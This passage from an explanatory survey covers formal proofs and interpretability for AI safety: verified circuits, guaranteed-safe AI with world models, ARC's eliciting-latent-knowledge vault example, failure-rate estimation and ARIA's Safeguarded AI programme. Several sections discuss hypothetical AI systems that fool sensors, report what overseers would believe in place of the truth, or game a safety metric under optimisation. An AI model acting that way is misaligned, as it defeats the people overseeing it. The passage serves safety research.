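Even after retraining, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were certain to remain in the top 20 throughout the box. The proof calculates the lowest and highest value each feature can take. A feature is certain to stay if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. This test may miss some features that do stay, because it assumes that all the other features can reach their highest values at once.

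Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number mainly to the fragility of GPT-2. This is plausible given how often a synonym changes its prediction, but it is hard to tell how much of the low number comes from that fragility and how much from the remaining gap between the stand-in and the model.

A small δ would not prove that the labels are right, either, because the bound concerns only the reconstructed vector and the formula does not include labels such as "biology". Ladner and Althoff cite a study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on randomly initialised models received interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. They also warn that a stand-in may lack a feature for something dangerous, so a monitor could not show it. A direction can also carry information that the model does not use in the way the direction's label suggests, as parasite features do.

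### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these bounds applies to only one layer at a time. A new input can also fall outside the boxes around sampled paraphrases, as it can with the boxes that Mangal and colleagues drew around photographs.

Ladner and Althoff propose to close this gap by proving that every output of one block, for inputs in its box, lies inside the next block's box. If this held for each pair of neighbouring blocks, a proof about the first box would extend to the whole model. They have not achieved this yet. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, the boxes are about five times too small. Engineers could enlarge the boxes, use more computation to get tighter limits, or retrain the model to be less sensitive, but enlarging one block's box also gives later blocks more to cover.

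In this scheme, each stand-in reads the model's real hidden vector, so its error does not pass to the next one. Running the stand-ins one after another in place of the model would be more demanding, because their errors would carry forward. If each stand-in added an error of 1 and each block could double the errors it received, the bound after 12 blocks would be 4,095.

### Circuits that provably match

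Another approach is to keep part of the original network, called a circuit, and prove that this part is enough. Interpretability researchers usually find circuits by removing components and testing the remainder on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces these tests with proofs.

They give the full network and the circuit the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their output scores cannot differ by more than a chosen tolerance. Starting from the whole network, they remove one component at a time and keep each change only if the proof still succeeds. The four networks classify small photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or estimate an aircraft's position (TaxiNet). The components are single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect small image patterns,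 in the other three.

| Network | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the region | Size of sampled circuit | Size of proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The proved circuits match throughout the region by construction and are only slightly larger, but they take minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Each region consists of small neighbourhoods around a batch of images. Hadad and colleagues find a separate circuit for each batch, so they do not give one circuit that explains the network on all images.

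The removed components also need values. Researchers often set them to zero or to their average, but the full network might never produce that combination of values. Hadad and colleagues therefore also prove that the circuit's answer stays within the tolerance when the removed components take any values they could have over a region of inputs. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed this stricter test.

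Smaller circuits are easier to read, but removing components one by one may stop too early. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines its components by exclusive or and outputs x₂. Four of its components are:

```
v₁ = x₂      v₂ = x₁      v₃ = x₁      v₄ = x₁ xor x₂
```

The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is correct because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out. Removing either one alone breaks the circuit, yet removing both leaves v₁, which is correct by itself. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a correct circuit incorrect. They also show that requiring both guarantees ensures this property, under certain conditions on the regions.

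The circuit that remains may not be unique. In the toy network, {v₂, v₄} also produces x₂, and nothing can be removed from it. Proving that a circuit is sufficient therefore doesn't solve the problem Méloux and colleagues found, that several explanations can fit the same network. The circuit's filters are also unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what they represent.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

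An explanation can also help by shortening a proof about behaviour. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers with a single attention layer, trained to output the largest number in a short sequence. It proves lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible sequences.

The simplest proof runs the model on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are about 16.8 million sequences, and each extra position multiplies the total by 64. The models attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can use this explanation to cover many sequences at once, by checking how much more strongly the model attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies them.

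Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter limits on accuracy. An incorrect explanation could not lead to a false guarantee, because the proof would fail or give a weak limit.

The main obstacle resembled the growth of error in approximate simulation. Parts of the weights looked like unexplained noise, so a short proof had to assume the worst case for each part. These worst-case errors accumulated through the calculation, although most of the noise probably cancels out in the real model.

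Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, test the explanation itself. They divide both the network and its explanation into steps. One function translates hidden values into readable ones, and another translates them back. Their axioms require each readable step to agree with the corresponding part of the network and to leave the network's output unchanged when it replaces that part. The axioms apply both to single steps and to everything up to a given step, because errors too small to matter in one step may add up over several.

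Palumbo and colleagues' main example is a transformer that decides whether a logical formula with two-part clauses can be true. In their explanation, the model first identifies the clauses and then tries different combinations of true and false for the variables. The axioms allow a small share of failures, which they estimate from sampled formulas. Their evidence is therefore statistical and, unlike the accuracy proofs of Gross and colleagues, guarantees nothing about formulas that differ from those in the sample.

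## Safety specifications about the world

The machine-room rule is meant to protect people, but the proof is about a set of names. It assumes that everyone who enters the room registers at the door. If somebody climbs in through a window, the program can satisfy its specification and still start the machine with a person inside. An engineer can prevent this by barring the window, but an AI system that gives advice, runs equipment or writes software can affect people in far more ways. A specification that forbids harming them has to refer to things outside the program.

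### A model of the world beside the network

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the relevant part of the world in the proof. By their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms.
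- The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

They use "safety" for the most important requirements of any kind, which is broader than Alpern and Schneider's technical sense.

The world model lets a specification cover outcomes as well as outputs. A specification limited to inputs and outputs can require a network to brake when the gap is below 15 m. A requirement that the car never hit anyone also needs a description of how cars and people move.

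Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The scale runs from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. These are some of the options:

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | Near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can read | causal models that experts have fully audited | a model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics |
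| Safety specification | prose that a black-box AI system interprets | logical rules with learned basic terms | hand-written rules for comprehensive safety |
| Verifier | ad hoc tests | an automated search that would eventually cover every input | a proof, or a sound limit on the probability of failure |

The highest level for world models needs no model, because the specification holds in every possible world. For verifiers, only the top three levels count as strong guarantees. One system can mix levels by combining, for example, a rigorous model of its sensors with a much looser model of the people around it.

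A control envelope combines a hand-written specification with a world model made up of equations of motion. A concept map supplies the learned terms used in a logical rule.

The proposal also contains a retrieve relation. A world model is a sound abstraction of physics if some relation between physical states and model states satisfies a condition that, leaving probabilities aside, looks like this:

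```
physical step, then translate   ⊆   translate, then model step
```

This is the result rule with the physical world as the implementation, so the model has to be an over-approximation of that world.

### Where the specification's terms are

In this design, the AI system proposes an action, and the verifier works out the possible effects in the world model. Terms such as "gap" or "person" are model variables that people have written or audited, so nobody has to read the AI system's hidden state. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds even if the AI system remains uninterpretable.

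The hidden state matters again if the world model is itself a trained network, because the specification's terms then have to come from that network's activations. It also matters if the specification mentions what the AI system "believes", as in a rule that a chatbot must never give advice it believes to be harmful. Checking this would require reliably extracting the chatbot's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider difficult for black-box models.

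### Writing down "harm"

A rule against harmful advice is hard to formalise even if it doesn't mention beliefs. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general.

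A measurable substitute for safety may work until a system optimises for it. Suppose a factory's specification limits the number of reported injuries. In ordinary conditions, fewer reports probably mean fewer injuries, but a planner searching for any way to meet the limit might discourage reports by making the form more complicated. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable under strong optimisation.

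Their main reply is that many useful specifications don't need a general definition of harm. Engineers can prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. They can define safety for a whole car in terms of collisions, even if nobody can define what it means for its camera network to recognise a pedestrian correctly. They can also choose conservative conditions that forbid more than necessary. AI systems could help people compare two draft specifications by finding cases where the drafts differ.

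Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty isn't unique to theirs. The comparison is fair, but an engineer who wants to prove something about harm still needs a formula for harm.

The companies that build general-purpose assistants mostly describe the intended behaviour in prose. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, replaces a list of standalone principles with explanations of why a model should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency and care, because it thinks more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. Both documents are closest to the option in which a black-box AI system interprets a specification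 written in prose.

Much of this prose doesn't translate into a formal predicate, because a value such as "care" doesn't define a set of abstract states. The firm rules are better candidates, but someone would still have to define their terms.

### A vault with a camera

Even a simple, concrete predicate can be hard to find in a network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies this problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A retrieve function performs this mapping.

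In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI system can operate it. A network called the predictor takes the camera images so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a search picks the plan with the best rating.

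The search may find a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake or makes the camera show an old picture. The predicted video then looks excellent. But to predict that video, the predictor presumably had to account for the camera tampering, so its hidden state should contain that information.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a learned model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on situations that people understand well enough to give the right answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator reports what the predictor's hidden state represents, while the human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan.

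| Situation | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | diamond | in the room | in the room |
| Clumsy theft | empty pedestal | gone | gone |
| Theft with a deceived camera | diamond | gone | in the room |

Training can include the first two situations. The reporter is needed for the third, but people cannot label that situation correctly because they would believe the camera.

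Christiano and colleagues illustrate the direct translator by assuming that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a set of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space that records what is there. The direct translator would search these points for the diamond and report which of the person's values matches its location.

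More sensors would make deception harder, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that provably detect tampering and erase their secret keys when it happens. These sensors would stop an attack on the camera's electronics, but not a robber who puts a convincing picture in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues also object to relying on people to keep adding sensors to counter a powerful system that is searching for plans that fool the existing ones.

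### The obligation that nobody can check

Christiano and colleagues do not use the terms of data refinement, but restating their problem in those terms shows where a proof would fail. The reporter is a candidate retrieve function, and the diamond's location is the abstract state (a fuller version would also include the robber and the camera). The initial-state rule is easy to check, because somebody can look at the pedestal before the system takes over. The proof would fail at the result rule, which compares the reporter's answer after each of the vault's actions with the location that the function δ gives. The rules of Othello supply δ for that game, but δ for the vault would have to be right even for plans too complicated for people to follow. Anyone who could write down such a function could use it to judge the plans directly and wouldn't need a reporter.

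Using people's own understanding of the vault as δ is even worse. Suppose a plan exploits a property of transistors that no person knows about to corrupt the camera's memory, and a robber takes the diamond. According to people's understanding, the diamond is still there. The human simulator gives the same answer, so it passes the check. The direct translator, which is the reporter we want, reports that the diamond is gone, so it fails.

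The visible outputs don't help either. In the machine room, START's answers ruled out wrong translations, but in the vault the predictor outputs only images, and a diamond and a perfect fake produce the same image. The vault's specification exists to distinguish the two. Yet if no later observation could tell them apart, the distinction would be implementation bias under Jones's test, and a programmer would be free to drop it.

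Interventions have a similar limit. When the camera works normally, editing the part of the hidden state that represents the diamond should change the predicted image. When the camera shows an old picture, the same edit leaves the predicted image unchanged, so an experimenter cannot use the image to confirm the translation in the cases that matter.

### Why perfect feedback is not enough

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems about part of this problem. It defines a truthful answer as a correct one, and an honest answer as the value that the AI system considers most probable. In suitable environments, a capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to train an honest system.

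They then prove two results about the evaluator who gives the rewards. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs optimally will imitate the evaluator, including the mistakes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among systems with optimal behaviour may produce either an honest system or an imitator.

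Their example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels code that is simple enough to label without error. Predicting whether code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say give the same answers on all the labeled code, but different answers on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem says that an imitator may result, not how likely it is. It also leaves room for methods that look inside the network and prefer one kind of calculation to another. Christiano and colleagues had tried several such preferences on paper and found a possible failure for each:

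- Prefer the simpler reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But for a large enough predictor, the dictionary could be longer than the model of human reasoning.
- Prefer a reporter that uses early results of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out that the diamond has gone before it works out whether anyone will notice. But a clever robber may first make sure that nobody can notice. A reporter that stops as soon as it finds that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would then answer too early, and wrongly.

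They had no complete solution, but they thought a carefully chosen data set might still give the translator an advantage in computing time.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and asks in deployment for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The model is meant to learn how answers change as oversight improves and extend the pattern. But if training included no ideal evaluator, the model's behaviour in training cannot by itself show that it extends the pattern correctly.

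### Missing concepts and changing networks

Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables. Christiano and colleagues consider the harder case where the variables differ, which they call ontology mismatch. For example, a predictor might represent atoms but have no variable for a diamond, or it might predict society from general principles that don't mention individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences that don't fit either pattern, since large language models already contain many calculations that nobody recognises.

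A translation from atoms to diamonds should exist, though it may be long. It is less clear what a translation would be for a concept with no counterpart in the network. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's model of the world. The names missing from the machine room's head count are a simple example of such a variable.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about cases in which the information is present in an unfamiliar form. They compare the task to receiving the program that simulates our universe. Discovering the universe's rules from scratch might take thousands of years, but people who had the program might recognise the right correspondence much sooner because it would explain so much at once. They concede that they cannot yet say how people would know a correspondence is right.

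A translation that works today may also fail after retraining. Suppose the translator decides whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If retraining changes what those variables represent, the translator's answers become meaningless. The human simulator keeps working because it uses only the predicted video. If a reporter still gives sensible answers after extensive retraining, it may never have read the network's own concepts, or retraining may have left those concepts unchanged.

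Christiano and colleagues considered using this difference in training by penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsensical answers for any other.

A separate world model avoids much of this trouble. Retraining the AI system doesn't change the meaning of "person" in a model that people wrote, so engineers only have to verify the retrained system's behaviour.

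### Can the world model be good enough?

The separate model has to be accurate, but critics doubt that anyone can accurately model a world full of people. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a model of human behaviour is unlikely to be both readable and highly accurate. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for instance, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from physical laws alone.

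They handle human behavior with nondeterminism. The model lists a range of things a person might do, and the proof has to cover all of them. The highway envelope did this by letting the car in front change speed at any time. This works well for a car that can always brake. For a chatbot, if the model lets people do anything with a piece of advice, almost no advice can be proved harmless, but a narrower model might leave out something a person actually does.

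Dalrymple and colleagues make three further replies. The first is that a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. However, someone has to justify the value of ε, and the use of powerful AI will itself create situations that no earlier data describe.

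They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough for a good model to exist. This is a strong argument that accurate prediction is possible, but it doesn't show that people could read the model. The vault's predictor, for example, is accurate, yet no one knows how to translate its model into terms people understand.

The last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Someone can then challenge the assumption that nobody enters by the window. With a network trained only on examples, that assumption would be implicit in the data.

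### Estimating failure instead of excluding it

ARC's present programme gives up the demand for a proof. According to a personal account by one of its researchers, ARC hopes to proceed in four steps:

1. Watch a model's training and record structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Use that structure to improve an estimator that works from the weights instead of from sampled outputs.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the likely inputs to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure.
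4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. ARC wants to infer such failure rates from how the model works, without first seeing a failure.

Its guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour already seen. The account illustrates this with a problem about whole numbers. Give every number up to 2³⁰ a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find 520 with +1 and 480 with −1:

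```
sampling:      (520 − 480) / 1,000   =  0.04
ARC's method:  (520 − 480) / 2³⁰     ≈  0.00000004
```

Sampling assumes that the other roughly one billion numbers resemble the first thousand. ARC's method starts from a reason to expect an average of zero, and each checked number changes only its own contribution to that average. The reason is good here because mathematicians have proved that the two scores are about equally common. If such a presumption is wrong, ARC expects that some further argument will explain why and can correct the estimate.

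For one type of network with random weights, ARC has a method that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. It calculates how the distribution of the inputs changes from layer to layer. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure that random weights lack. An ARC researcher writes that the group doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem about turning such structure into better estimates.

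An estimate is also weaker than the bounds that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier, because it can be too low. Training a model to lower the estimate could make this worse by favouring models whose failures the estimate leaves out. ARC therefore needs an estimator that remains accurate when models are trained to lower its estimates.

The programme doesn't remove the need for a specification, either. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, ARC needs a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. An ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty, as in the vault problem, is distinguishing making the world good from making the user think it is good. A tool for detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reasons might help, but that work is mostly on hold, and nobody has yet stated the idea as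 a precise conjecture.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was to be the largest practical test of Dalrymple's approach. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which checks its outputs before they take effect.

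The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand in November 2025. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the strand was supposed to develop. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead. Ammann also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

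The programme now has £59 million and will run until the end of 2027, with Ammann as director and Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects to find out whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, but the first-round projects will continue to their scheduled end.

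ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cyber defence, not to a failure to build world models. But the new focus does avoid the hardest problem of specification. Engineers have already defined the messages and memory that a firewall rule can refer to, but a rule about harm can't be written in those terms.

Ammann still intends to extend the tools to physical systems and scientific models. One kind of specification in the thesis limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. As AI systems take over more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore also funding work on ways to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they rely on a proof.
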